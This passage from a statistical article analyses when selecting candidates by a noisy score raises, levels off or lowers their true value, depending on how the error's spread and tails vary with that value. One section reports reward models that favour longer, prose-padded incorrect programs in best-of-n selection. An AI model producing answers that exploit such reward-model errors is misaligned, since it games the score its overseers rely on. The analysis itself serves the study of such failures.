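The first factor is the share of candidates worth v. The other two give the density of the error that such a candidate needs to score u. For u = 100, the product is largest at v = 3.8. Candidates with this score are worth 3.9 on average, and about 95 per cent of them are worth between 3.3 and 4.6.

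This is a compromise between the rarity of large errors and the rarity of high values. A candidate worth 2 would need an error of 13 standard deviations to score 100, which is practically impossible. A candidate worth 6 would need an error of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, but only one candidate in a billion is worth at least that much. A candidate worth 3.8 needs an error of about two standard deviations, and about one candidate in 14,000 is worth at least that much.

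If the same errors were distributed among the candidates at random, the expected true value at a score of 100 would be only 0.05 rather than 3.9. The difference comes entirely from which candidates have the large errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the opposite arrangement, in which mainly low-value candidates have large, heavy-tailed errors, and the expected true value falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises.

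For high scores, setting the derivative of the density to zero gives the likeliest true value approximately as

v ≈ log u − ½ · log(1 + v).

The first term dominates because a candidate worth log u has an error with standard deviation u, so an error of ordinary size is enough to reach the score. The second term is a small correction for the scarcity of such candidates. The true value therefore grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the score.

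| Score | Likeliest true value | Standard deviation of error at that value | Score ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 44 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 380 | 170 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 3,300 | 1,200 |

The same reasoning shows that E[V | U > t] grows without limit as t rises. For any c, candidates worth less than c have spreads below e^c, and those worth more than c + 1 have spreads at least 2.7 times as large. Because of the term in t², a high enough t removes nearly all candidates worth less than c from the survivors.

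### A good choice with an inflated score

In the last example, a chooser who keeps only scores above 100 selects very well. About five candidates in a million pass, and their average true value is 4.1. Selecting the same number by true value would give an average of 4.6. If the error instead had a constant standard deviation of 1 and the chooser kept the same share of top scorers, the average would be only 3.3.

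This happens even though the score correlates much less with true value overall, at 0.35 compared with 0.71 for the constant error. The large errors in the best candidates' scores lower the correlation, but they also make those candidates easy to find at the top of the list.

The scores are useless as estimates of value, however, unless they are corrected. A candidate who scores 100 is probably worth about 4, and one who scores 1,000 is probably worth about 6. If value and error were independent standard normal variables, halving every score would give the expected true value. Here no single factor works, because the exaggeration grows from 6-fold at a score of 10 to 1,200-fold at 10,000.

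Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the scores, so any transformation that preserves their order leaves the winner unchanged. Dividing every score by 26, for example, would make a score of 100 look about right without changing which candidate wins. Rescaling can therefore improve an estimate of the winner's value, which depends on the numbers themselves, but it can't improve the choice.

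The size of the estimates, and not only their order, matters when the chooser compares the winner with an option outside the ranking. Suppose a foundation has scored many research proposals whose values and errors follow the last example. The highest-scoring proposal has a score of 100, and the foundation could instead fund an established programme that it knows to be worth 5. That proposal is a good choice among the proposals, but it has less than a 1 per cent chance of being worth more than the programme. A foundation that took the score literally would fund the proposal, which is worth about 4, instead of the programme.

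Some inflation occurs with any error, even one of constant spread. For normal value and error, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average amount by which the highest of n scores overstates the winner's value as

s · √(1 − λ) · m_n,

where s is the standard deviation of the error, λ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true value, and m_n is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. If value and error both have standard deviation 1 and there are 1,000 candidates, m_n is 3.24 and the overstatement is 2.3, half of an average winning score of 4.6. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends adjusting high estimates downwards with Bayes' rule. A spread that grows with value makes this adjustment much larger, though a chooser who knows σ(v) can still calculate it.

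Wide errors also go in both directions, so some of the best candidates get very low scores. In the last example, the most likely true value for a score of −100 is 3.8, the same as for a score of 100. This matters little to someone looking for a few excellent candidates, because about half of the large errors are positive, but it is a serious problem for someone using the score to remove the worst candidates. If candidates are worth 0 or 1 and the spread is 0.5 + v, rejecting everyone who scores below −1 removes 9 per cent of the good candidates but only 2 per cent of the worthless ones. Emelianov and colleagues find the same reversal in their model, where selecting more than half of the candidates puts the group with the wider errors at a disadvantage.

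## Error that multiplies the true value

Many scores are wrong by a factor, not by a fixed amount. A forecaster may put a project's benefit at three times what it turns out to be, or at a third of it, whether the project is small or large. Such errors fit the equation

U = V × M,

where the true value V is positive and the factor M is independent of V. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* gives this model for devices that measure workers' exposure. The reading is the true exposure times a random factor that averages 1.

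The same paper contrasts this model with Berkson error, which arises when researchers give every worker in a group the same estimated exposure. Each worker's true exposure is then the estimate times a random factor that averages 1. The expected true value therefore equals the score even at the top of the ranking, so high scores need no correction. Under U = V × M, by contrast, scores vary more than true values, and the highest scores are usually higher than the true values behind them.

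The error's spread is proportional to V, so the best candidates again have the widest errors. The result of strong selection then depends on how often M is very large and how common very valuable candidates are.

### Taking logarithms

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log U = log V + log M.

Since M is independent of V, log M is independent of log V, so the log score, log V + log M, fits the additive model with independent error. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change which candidates are selected, but it allows the theorems of Kwa and colleagues to be applied with log V in place of V. A factor such as 1 + sZ, where Z is normal, is sometimes negative and then has no logarithm. But if V is positive, a negative factor gives a negative score, so a positive threshold excludes these candidates anyway.

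For the factor M, the condition of Theorem 6 becomes

P(M > e·m) / P(M > m) → 0 as m → ∞.

A lognormal factor satisfies this condition because its logarithm is normal. If log V also has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[log V | U > t] rises without limit as t increases. So does E[V | U > t], because the average of V is never less than the exponential of the average of log V.

Theorem 5, the no-gain result, requires log M to be subexponential, so M must have a heavier tail than any power law and therefore no finite mean. Lognormal error has a heavy enough tail to eliminate the gain when added to a light-tailed value, but not when it multiplies the value.

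As with independent added error, selection cannot do harm, because the chance of passing, P(M > t/v), never falls as v rises.

A large gain in log V can still be a small gain in V. Suppose half of the candidates have a value of 0.01 and half have a value of 1. Removing the low-value half raises the average of log V by 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold increase in V, but the average of V only rises from 0.505 to 1. Most of the gain in log V comes from removing candidates that contributed almost nothing to the average of V. Kwa and colleagues warn of a related mistake in training. Profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and a trading program whose reward squeezes profit into a fixed range is not rewarded for taking huge gains or losses into account.

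The theorems also do not determine how fast log V grows with the threshold t. If log V grows in proportion to log t, V grows like a power of t, but if it grows like log log t, V grows only like log t. Either rate can occur with the same lognormal factor, depending on the distribution of V.

### Lognormal value and a lognormal factor

Let log V and log M be normal with mean 0 and variances a and c. The formula for independent normal value and error then gives

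E[log V | U = u] = b · log u, where b = a / (a + c).

The exponent b is the share of the variance in log scores that comes from true value. At a given score, log V is still normal, with variance (1 − b)·a. The mean of a lognormal quantity is the exponential of its log mean plus half its log variance, so

E[V | U = u] = e^((1 − b)·a/2) · u^b.

If both log variances are 1, then b = 1/2 and the expected true value is 1.28 · √u. The expected true value is 12.8 for a score of 100 and 128 for a score of 10,000. The score is about 8 times the expected true value in the first case and 78 times in the second.

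A log variance of 1 describes a poor measurement, since M is above 2.7 or below 0.37 about a third of the time. With a more accurate score, b is closer to 1. A tenfold increase in score multiplies the expected true value by 10^b, which is 6.3 when b = 0.8, 3.2 when b = 0.5 and 1.6 when b = 0.2. In all three cases, the expected true value grows without limit as the score increases.

Candidates who score 100 have an expected true value of 12.8, but they vary widely. Their median true value is 10, and 95 per cent are worth between 2.5 and 40. A typical one has a true value of 10 and an error factor of 10, so value and error contribute equally to the score. If the score of 100 were instead the sum of two such lognormal quantities, one would be below 10 and the other above 90 in about 97 per cent of cases.

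About one candidate in 1,800 scores above 100. These candidates are worth 15.8 on average, compared with 1.6 for the whole pool, but a chooser who knew the true values and picked the same number with the highest true values would get an average of 35.

### Exponential value and a lognormal factor

The next example uses the same factor, with log mean 0 and log variance 1, but V is exponential with mean 1, so P(V > v) = e^(−v). Exceptional candidates are much rarer in this pool. About one candidate in 185 is worth more than 12.8 when V is lognormal, but only one in 360,000 when V is exponential.

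By Bayes' rule, the density of V among candidates who score u is proportional to

e^(−v) · exp(−(log u − log v)² / 2).

The first part is the share of candidates worth v, and the second reflects how likely a factor of u/v is. Taking the logarithm and setting the derivative to zero gives the likeliest true value as the solution of

v + log v = log u.

For large scores, v is therefore close to log u − log log u. Rearranging the equation shows that the most likely factor, u/v, equals e^v.

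| Score | Likeliest true value | Score ÷ value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.4 | 88,000 |

The gain is unbounded, as Theorem 6 requires, but each tenfold increase in score adds only about two points of true value. At a score of 100, the average true value is 4.3, somewhat higher than the most likely value. About one candidate in 19,000 scores above 100, and these candidates have an average true value of 4.5. The same number selected by true value would average 10.9.

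If the same lognormal quantity were added to V instead of multiplying it, Theorem 5 would apply and the expected true value would return to 1. At a score of 100, it would already be down to 1.06.

Suppose one candidate is worth 4 and another is worth 1. If the error is added, they need errors of 96 and 99 to score 100. The better one is only 16 per cent more likely to get there, because a difference of 3 in value is small next to an error of nearly 100. If the error multiplies the value, they need factors of 25 and 100, a ratio that stays the same at any threshold, and the better one is about 310 times as likely to reach 100.

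### A factor with a power-law tail

A lognormal factor becomes less and less likely to be e times larger as it grows. A power-law factor does not. If P(M > m) = m^(−α) for m above 1, then

P(log M > x) = e^(−αx),

so log M is exponential. The result of El-Mhamdi and Hoang on added exponential error then suggests a plateau. Gui and colleagues prove the general version for bounded true values. If independent error has an exponential tail with rate λ, a very high score reweights candidates of true value r in proportion to e^(λr). With log V as the true value and α as the rate, the weight is e^(α·log v), or v^α.

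The same weight follows without logarithms, and without bounds on V, from a result that Leo Breiman published in 1965. It uses a slightly broader definition of a power-law tail, which mathematicians call regular variation:

P(M > c·m) / P(M > m) → c^(−α) as m → ∞, for every c > 0.

*Breiman's lemma*, in the form that *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) gives, concerns independent, non-negative V and M. If M has such a tail with index α, and E[V^(α+ε)] is finite for some ε > 0, then V·M has a power-law tail with the same index, and for large t

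P(V·M > t) ≈ E[V^α] · P(M > t),

where the ratio of the two sides goes to 1. According to *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024), Breiman first stated the result only for α between 0 and 1.

The reasoning is short. A candidate worth v passes the threshold if M > t/v. By the definition of regular variation,

P(M > t/v) / P(M > t) → v^α.

With α = 2, a candidate worth 3 is therefore 9 times as likely to pass a high threshold as one worth 1, and the ratio stays at 9 as the threshold rises. Averaging v^α over the pool gives the lemma. This step requires taking the limit for all values of v at once, which a bound in *The tail empirical process for some long memory sequences* (2010) justifies. For any ε > 0, the likelihood that a candidate worth v passes, relative to one worth 1, is at most a constant times the larger of 1 and v^(α+ε). If V^(α+ε) has a finite mean,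 the most valuable candidates therefore cannot distort the average.

The expected true value of the survivors needs one more step. It is the average of V with each candidate weighted by its chance of passing:

E[V | U > t] = E[V · P(M > t/V | V)] / E[P(M > t/V | V)].

Dividing both parts by P(M > t) and letting t grow gives

E[V | U > t] → E[V^(α+1)] / E[V^α].

This last formula is a direct calculation from the published bound, not part of Breiman's lemma. It requires E[V^(α+1+ε)] to be finite for some ε > 0, which is a slightly stronger condition than the lemma needs.

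For an exponential V with mean 1, E[V^k] is k! for whole numbers k, and the plateau is α + 1. With α = 2, it is 6/2 = 3. If an error with the same tail were added to V instead of multiplying it, the limit would be 1. The next table uses P(M > m) = m^(−2) for m above 1.

| Threshold | Share of candidates who pass | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.7% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.0 |
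| 100 | 0.02% | 3.0 |

When the error multiplies the true value, a chooser who keeps the top 2 per cent does as well as one who keeps the top 0.02 per cent. If the error is added instead, the average true value of those kept is about 1.5 at a threshold of 10 but 1.02 at a threshold of 100, so stricter selection loses most of the gain made at the lower threshold. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) includes a lemma on the speed of this loss when value and error both have power-law tails and the error's is heavier. As u grows, the distribution of the value given that the sum exceeds u approaches the value's unconditional distribution at a rate of roughly 1/u if the two tail indices differ by more than one, and more slowly if they are closer.

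Best-of-n also nears its plateau early in other pools, where a few thousand candidates add almost nothing beyond the first few dozen. Gui and colleagues prove that with bounded values and exponentially distributed error, the gap between best-of-n and the plateau shrinks geometrically as n grows. Taking logarithms extends the result to error that multiplies V by a power-law factor, provided V lies between two positive limits.

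The plateau is higher when α is larger, because a lighter tail on M makes it harder for a poor candidate to get a large enough factor. For a lognormal V with log mean 0 and log variance 1, the plateau is e^(α + 1/2), which is 4.5 when α = 1 and 12.2 when α = 2, compared with an average of 1.6 for the whole pool. As α approaches 0, the plateau falls to the pool average, so selection gains nothing, as happens when the factor's tail is heavier than any power law.

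### When the value has a power-law tail too

The plateau exists only if the tail of V is light enough. If V also follows a power law, with index β, the average E[V^(α+1)] is finite only if β exceeds α + 1. If β lies between α and α + 1, the survivors' average rises without limit. Both results are the same as for added error.

If β is smaller than α, value and factor swap roles in Breiman's lemma, and P(V·M > t) is approximately E[M^β] · P(V > t). The highest scores then come mainly from candidates with exceptionally high true value. If β is also above 1, the average true value of candidates scoring above t grows in proportion to t.

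When the two indices are equal, the product again has a power-law tail with that index, as Dyszewski and Mikosch (2019), in *Homogeneous mappings of regularly varying vectors*, recall. The standard moment condition fails in this case, because E[V^(α+ε)] is infinite. *Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (2026) extends Breiman's lemma to cases where even E[V^α] is infinite. One example needs no general theorem. If V and M both satisfy P(Z > z) = z^(−α) for z above 1, their logarithms are exponential with the same rate. Given the sum of two such exponentials, each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the total. So log V is uniform between 0 and log u, and

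E[V | U = u] = (u − 1) / log u,

whatever the value of α. A score of 100 implies an expected true value of 21.5, although the median is only 10.

### The covariance rule for heavy-tailed error

Proportional spread is only one possibility. Take the general form U = V + σ(V)·Z again, and let Z be independent of V with a power-law upper tail of index α. A candidate worth v clears the threshold if Z > (t − v)/σ(v). For large t, subtracting v makes no difference, but dividing by σ(v) does:

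P(Z > (t − v)/σ(v)) / P(Z > t) → σ(v)^α.

Weighting each candidate accordingly gives

E[V | U > t] → E[V · σ(V)^α] / E[σ(V)^α].

Since E[V·W] = E[V]·E[W] + Cov(V, W) for any two quantities, the limit equals

E[V] + Cov(V, σ(V)^α) / E[σ(V)^α].

The denominator is positive, so the outcome of strong selection depends on the sign of the covariance between V and σ(V)^α. If the covariance is positive, the expected true value levels off above the average. If it is zero, as with independent error, where σ is constant, strong selection brings no gain. If it is negative, strong selection brings the expected true value below the average.

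The calculation relies on these conditions:

- Z is independent of V, and its upper tail is regularly varying with index α > 0. The tail index is then the same at every true value.
- For some ε > 0, both E[σ(V)^(α+ε)] and E[|V| · σ(V)^(α+ε)] are finite, and σ(V) is not zero for every candidate.
- V has a finite mean, and its upper tail is light enough that the average of V^(α+1+ε) over positive values is finite.

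The last condition ensures that top scores come from large errors and not from candidates whose true value is near the threshold. The rule does not require V to be positive. It fails if the tail index varies with v, because the candidates with the heaviest tail eventually account for all the top scores.

The weights σ^α are well established in financial statistics, where a common model multiplies a market's current volatility σ by a random shock Z. *Estimation of limiting conditional distributions* (2011) gives the distribution of a later return after an extreme one, and each possible level of the earlier volatility enters that distribution with weight σ^α. *Heavy tailed time series with extremal independence* (2013) gives the corresponding average. If σ₀ is the volatility on the day of the extreme return and σₕ the volatility h days later, the expected positive part of the later return is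 proportional to

E[σₕ · σ₀^α] / E[σ₀^α],

for α above 1. An extreme return is evidence of high volatility in the same way that an extreme score is evidence of a wide error. Replacing σₕ with the true value V gives the plateau. The covariance rule for selection is therefore a calculation along the lines of these published results, and the term V in the score is the only new element.

The simplest application is to answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are correct, and score errors are twice as wide for correct answers as for incorrect ones, with α = 3. A correct answer is then 2³ = 8 times as likely as an incorrect one to get an extreme score. The odds of being correct rise from 1 to 4 in the pool to 8 to 4 at the top, so accuracy levels off at 67 per cent. Gui and colleagues prove that, for right and wrong answers with any score distributions, the odds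 at a given score are the original odds times the ratio of the two score densities. In this example, that ratio approaches 8 as the score rises. With normal errors and the same two spreads, accuracy would approach 100 per cent.

### Reading the plateau off the slope and the tail index

If the spread follows σ(v) = v^b and V is exponential with mean 1, the limit has a simple form:

E[V^(αb+1)] / E[V^(αb)] = 1 + αb.

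Here b is the slope of the log-log plot of spread against value.

| Slope b | Limit when α = 2 | Limit when α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |

The pool average is 1, so the first row shows harm and the second shows no gain. With α = 2, a standard error of 0.3 in the slope becomes 0.6 in the predicted plateau, so a chooser with an estimated slope of 0.2 could not rule out harm.

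If the spread only rises or only falls as true value increases, the covariance is positive or negative respectively. Otherwise, its sign can depend on the tail index α. Suppose 5 per cent of candidates are worth 0, 65 per cent are worth 1 and 30 per cent are worth 2, for an average of 1.25, and their errors have spreads of 3, 1 and 2 respectively. With α = 2, the weights are 9, 1 and 4, and the expected true value settles at 1.33, a small gain. With α = 5, the weights are 243, 1 and 32, and it settles at 0.89, which is worse than choosing at random. The worthless candidates are rare, but they have the widest errors, and a larger α, which means a lighter tail, increases the advantage this gives them. For very large α, nearly all the weight falls on the group with the widest spread, which is also the group selection ends up favouring when errors are normal.

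A chooser can estimate the plateau without fitting σ(v) or α. Candidates worth v are over-represented in proportion to σ(v)^α both among extreme positive errors and among extreme scores, so the two groups have the same average true value. In a sample with careful measurements, the chooser can take, say, the 200 candidates with the largest positive errors and average their careful measurements. If that average exceeds the whole sample's average, strong selection should help. For an exponential V with proportional spread and α = 2, the estimate would centre on about 3 with a standard error of 0.12. The method depends on the errors having power-law tails, which the chooser can again check by repeating the calculation with fewer, larger errors.

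### Multiplied and added errors together

Real scores often contain both multiplicative and additive error. A reviewer may misjudge a proposal by some factor, and a clerk may then enter the wrong number. We can write such a score as U = V·M + X, with V, M and X independent.

If M is lognormal and V is lognormal or exponential, any added error X with a power-law tail eventually eliminates the gain, because V·M has a lighter tail than X. If M also has a power-law tail, X eliminates the gain when its tail index is smaller than M's and makes no difference in the limit when its index is larger.

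If the indices are equal, both errors matter. Suppose that very large values of X are k times as common as equally large values of M. A candidate worth v then passes a high threshold in proportion to v^α + k, and the limit is

(E[V^(α+1)] + k · E[V]) / (E[V^α] + k).

For an exponential V with α = 2 and k = 1, this is 7/3, or about 2.3, instead of 3. With k = 10, it falls to 1.3, which removes most of the gain from the proportional error.

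## When the error is widest among bad or middling candidates

When the error is widest for poor candidates, strong selection favours them. Suppose again that true values v are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that the error is normal with standard deviation 1.5 − v, which falls from 1.5 for the worst candidates to 0.5 for the best. At a threshold of 3, a candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least two standard deviations, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. A candidate worth 1 needs at least four, which happens about three times in 100,000. The worst candidate is therefore about 700 times as likely to pass as the best.

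| Threshold | Share of candidates who pass | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 0.09 |

Mild selection still helps a little. At a threshold of 1.5, every candidate needs an error of at least one standard deviation to pass, so those that pass are a random sample of the pool. At higher thresholds, those that pass are worse than the pool, and their average falls towards 0.

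### Where the reversal begins

The point at which a worse candidate overtakes a better one is easy to calculate. Let the worse candidate have value v₁ and spread σ₁, and the better one value v₂ and a smaller spread σ₂. They are equally likely to pass when the threshold lies the same number z of standard deviations above each of them, so that v₁ + zσ₁ = v₂ + zσ₂. This gives

z = (v₂ − v₁) / (σ₁ − σ₂),

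the difference in value divided by the difference in spread. In the example above, z is 1. If the spread fell only from 1.1 to 1, z would be 10, and no real pool contains normal errors of ten standard deviations. A slight fall in the spread is therefore harmless in practice, although the theoretical limit is still the worst candidate.

The formula also explains why, in Gui and colleagues' simulations with a falling spread, larger pools gave worse winners at the four levels of correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 but not at 0.9 or 0.95. At those four levels, the best results came from choosing among 4, 6, 12 and 32 candidates respectively. For the best and worst possible candidates in these simulations, z is 1.1 at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6 at 0.8 and 6.0 at 0.95. An error of six standard deviations occurs about once in a billion draws, so 512 candidates are far too few to show the reversal at 0.95.

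The losses were large where they appeared. At the lowest correlation, the winner from 512 candidates was worth 1.94 less than the winner from 4. No candidate was worth more than 1.73, so this is the case mentioned earlier in which the winner was worse than a random pick. Strong selection lost 0.6 even at a correlation of 0.8, where the score put 83 per cent of pairs of candidates in the right order.

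Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers had a smaller share of correct ones than the whole pool. All six involved the same programming benchmark. In four of them, the reward model ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not, so a simple bias could explain the failure. Eurus-RM-7B better fits the pattern of wider errors among incorrect answers. It ranked pairs correctly slightly more than half the time, and the accuracy of its top choice was highest when it chose between two programs and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure the spread of the model's errors.

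The incorrect programs with the highest scores were about 13 per cent longer than other incorrect programs, more likely to include a description of the function and explanatory prose, and not obviously broken. This fits a suggestion by Kwa and colleagues that answers with very high errors may have features that raise a reward model's score but make the answers worse by the true standard. The programs that Eurus scored highest were better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them but worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did, so testing a score on one source of candidates doesn't show that it is safe on another.

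### Errors only among middling candidates

Strong selection can fail even when every candidate's error has a light tail and an average of zero, as in the example by Kwa and colleagues with errors only in a middle band. The true values in that example are standard normal. The errors are normal with variance 4 for true values between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. A test for heavy tails would not detect the problem, because every error is either normal or zero.

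As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the candidates who pass approaches 1, not the pool average of 0, as Kwa and colleagues state. A candidate outside the middle band can pass a high threshold t only by being worth more than t, and the probability of this shrinks like exp(−t²/2). A candidate inside the band needs an error of about t, and because the error there has a standard deviation of 2, the probability shrinks more slowly, like exp(−t²/8). Nearly all the candidates who pass therefore come from the band. The error's spread is constant within the band, so selection favours the better candidates there, as it does with independent normal error, and those who pass concentrate at the top edge, V = 1.

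The gain levels off instead of being zero, but the example still shows what it was meant to show. If every candidate had an error with variance 4, the gain would be unbounded. Removing the errors of the best candidates makes the score more accurate but limits the gain. The next table gives the expected true value at several scores.

| Score | Errors only in the middle band | Same error for everyone |
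|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.0 |

At a score of 2, the more accurate measurement is better, because many candidates with that score really are worth 2. Almost none of those who score 4 are worth 4, and most are ordinary candidates with lucky errors. The recovery towards 1 has little practical value, since only about four candidates in ten million score above 10.

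Kwa takes the example to show that success with light-tailed errors is fragile when the true value has an even lighter tail. Selection then succeeds "for the wrong reason", because it works only if the score overestimates excellent candidates as much as mediocre ones. An excellent candidate with an accurate score loses to a mediocre one with a large positive error.

The gain is still unbounded if the best candidates have somewhat narrower errors than the middling ones. Suppose candidates outside the band have errors with standard deviation d instead of zero. Their chance of reaching a high score t then shrinks like exp(−t²/(2(1 + d²))), because value and error both contribute to the score. This is slower than the band's exp(−t²/8) if d is above √3, or about 1.73. If the true value had a standard deviation above 2, the gain would be unbounded even with no error outside the band, because enough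 of the best candidates would have high scores to outnumber the lucky candidates from the band.

An error spread with a smooth peak at V = 0 does remove the whole gain. With σ(v) = 2e^(−v²/2), the expected true value at a high score u is about 1/u, or 0.1 at a score of 10. Because of the t² term discussed earlier, high scorers come mostly from near the peak, with only a small shift towards better candidates that shrinks as the score rises. The position of the peak therefore determines which candidates are selected. If an examination is least reliable for students somewhat below average, very strict selection by score would converge on those students.

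### Errors that grow in both directions from zero

Proportional error is safe when true values are positive. When V can be negative, the spread is proportional to |V|, and the worst candidates can have the widest errors. Gui and colleagues consider the score

U = V · (1 + ε),

where ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and V lies between a lowest and a highest value. By their Proposition 3.4, selection converges on the value with the widest error. If the worst outcome is larger in magnitude than the best, that is the worst outcome.

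Suppose a fund chooses among projects that could lose up to 10 million or gain up to 2 million, and that s is 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 10 million for the worst projects and 2 million for the best. By the formula above, z is 12/8, or 1.5, so the worst and best projects each have about a 7 per cent chance of scoring above 5 million. At a threshold of 20 million, the worst projects still pass about once in 740 times, while the best practically never do.

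This reversal depends on lopsided values and very poor measurement. If the best projects could gain 8 million and s were 0.5, z would be 18, so the fund would never see the reversal. A losing project also gets a positive score only when 1 + ε is negative, so that the forecast has the wrong sign. This happens 2.3 per cent of the time with s = 0.5 and 16 per cent with s = 1. If forecasters can misjudge the size of a result but never its sign, a positive threshold excludes every losing project.

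When several values share the widest error, selection converges on the best of them. If the best and worst outcomes have the same magnitude, their errors are equally wide, so selection converges on the best outcome. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with such symmetric values, larger pools kept giving better winners, up to the limit of 512, whether the true values were evenly spread or normally distributed. They conclude that error that widens with |V| is not enough to cause harm.

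### How fast the spread can grow

For true values without limits, the outcome depends on how fast the spread grows. Let V be standard normal and let σ(v) = |v|^k, where k is positive. The following is a direct calculation to leading order, not a published theorem. The logarithm of the density of V among candidates who score u contains the terms

−v²/2 − u²/(2|v|^(2k)) + u·v/|v|^(2k),

and its remaining terms are the same for v and −v.

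The first two terms are also the same for v and −v. They determine how far from zero the top scorers are, in either direction. Their sum is largest at

|v| = (k·u²)^(1/(2k+2)),

which grows like u^(1/(k+1)). High scorers therefore form two groups, one very good and one very bad, and the distance of both from zero increases with the score.

Only the third term differs between the two groups. The log-odds of good to bad are therefore 2u·|v|^(1−2k), which scales as u^((2−k)/(k+1)). As u grows, the odds increase without limit for k below 2, so almost all top scorers are good. For k = 2, the odds settle at about 4 to 1, and for k above 2, they approach 1 to 1.

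Even then the average can rise, because the two groups keep moving outwards. When the odds are nearly even, the share of good candidates minus the share of bad ones is about half the logarithm of the odds, or u·|v|^(1−2k). Multiplying this by |v| gives

E[V | U = u] ≈ u·|v|^(2−2k),

which changes like u^((3−k)/(k+1)). The exponent is positive for k below 3 and negative for k above 3.

| k | Odds of good to bad at the top | Expected true value at score u |
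|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grow without limit | Grows like u^(1/2) |
| 2 | About 4 to 1 | Grows like u^(1/3) |
| 2.5 | Approach 1 to 1 | Grows like u^(1/7) |
| 3 | Approach 1 to 1 | Settles at 1/√3, or 0.58 |
| 4 | Approach 1 to 1 | Falls to 0 like u^(−1/5) |

At k = 3, almost no candidate is worth close to the average of 0.58. At a score of 100, numerical integration gives an average of 0.61, with 59 per cent of candidates worth about 3.6 and 41 per cent worth about −3.7. Choosing a single candidate is therefore a gamble at close to even odds. The same is true for k between 2 and 3, where the gain is formally unbounded.

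The boundary at 3 also requires the pool to be exactly balanced around zero, where the error vanishes. If V has mean m, the logarithm of the odds has an extra term, 2m·|v|, which eventually outweighs the other term when k is above 1. For any such k, a pool with an average slightly above zero gives an unbounded gain, and one with an average slightly below zero gives an unbounded loss.

The effect appears at moderate scores. With k = 2 and a score of 30, the expected true value is 2.1 if the pool average is 0, and 82 per cent of candidates with that score are good. If the pool average is −0.5, the expected true value is −2.9, and 88 per cent are bad. When errors grow this fast, knowing whether the typical candidate is slightly helpful or slightly harmful therefore matters more than knowing the exact value of k.

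### Equal spread but thicker tails among worse candidates

Strong selection can do unlimited harm even when the spread is the same at every true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this in their Theorem 6. Their true values are all negative, with −V exponential, so the average is −1 and there is no lower limit. The error has mean 0 and the same variance at every value, but its upper tail follows a power law whose index depends on the value:

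α(v) = 3 + 1/(1 − v).

The index is 4 for the best candidates, at v = 0, and falls towards 3 as the value gets worse, so extreme errors are more common among worse candidates. Each candidate also has a one-half chance of a fixed negative error, which keeps the mean at zero. The scale is then adjusted to equalise the variances.

Ignoring factors that matter less, a candidate with true value v passes a threshold t with probability of about t^(−3) · exp(−log t/(1 − v)). The second factor favours worse candidates, increasingly so as t grows, but very bad candidates are rare because their frequency is proportional to e^v. For large t, the most likely true value of a candidate who passes is therefore about 1 − √(log t). Both this value and the expected true value go to minus infinity as t grows.

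The average value of the candidates who pass falls extremely slowly as the threshold rises. If the error has variance 1, about 25 candidates in a million pass a threshold of 10, and their average value is −1.1, barely below the pool's average. At a threshold of 1,000 the average is −2.4, but only about five candidates in a trillion pass. The theorem shows that equal variances offer no guarantee, but someone choosing from thousands of candidates would not notice the loss.

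A larger difference in tails could cause harm sooner, and a log-log plot of spread against value would not reveal the difference, because the fitted slope would be zero. The covariance rule assumes the same tail index everywhere, so it would predict no gain when the actual result was harm. A direct test would not easily detect the difference either, as simulations by Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou showed for a much larger change in tail index.

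### An error scale that shrinks as value rises

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the harm arrives much sooner. V is exponential with mean 1, so the lowest possible value is 0. If the smallest possible error is 1, the chance that a candidate worth v has an error above x is

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · (x^(b−1) − 1)) for x above 1.

With b = 2, the error is 1 plus an exponential quantity with mean 1/v, so the errors of a candidate worth 0.1 are ten times as spread out as those of a candidate worth 1. For any b of at least 2, the error has a light tail at every positive true value. Over the whole pool, however, it has a power-law tail with index b − 1, because some candidates always have true values close to 0 and very large errors.

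If the errors had the same overall distribution but were independent of V, Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues would apply, and the expected true value would return to 1. With the errors assigned as they are here, it falls to 0. The share of candidates worth v is proportional to e^(−v), and multiplying this by the chance of an error above x gives a quantity proportional to exp(−v · x^(b−1)). Candidates with such large errors therefore have an average value of x^(−(b−1)). Since almost all very high scores come from large errors,

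E[V | U > t] ≈ t^(−(b−1)).

For b = 2 and a threshold of 20, the survivors are the top 5 per cent by score, but their true value averages about 0.05. The bottom 5 per cent by true value would average 0.025, so the chooser has come close to picking the worst candidates in the pool.

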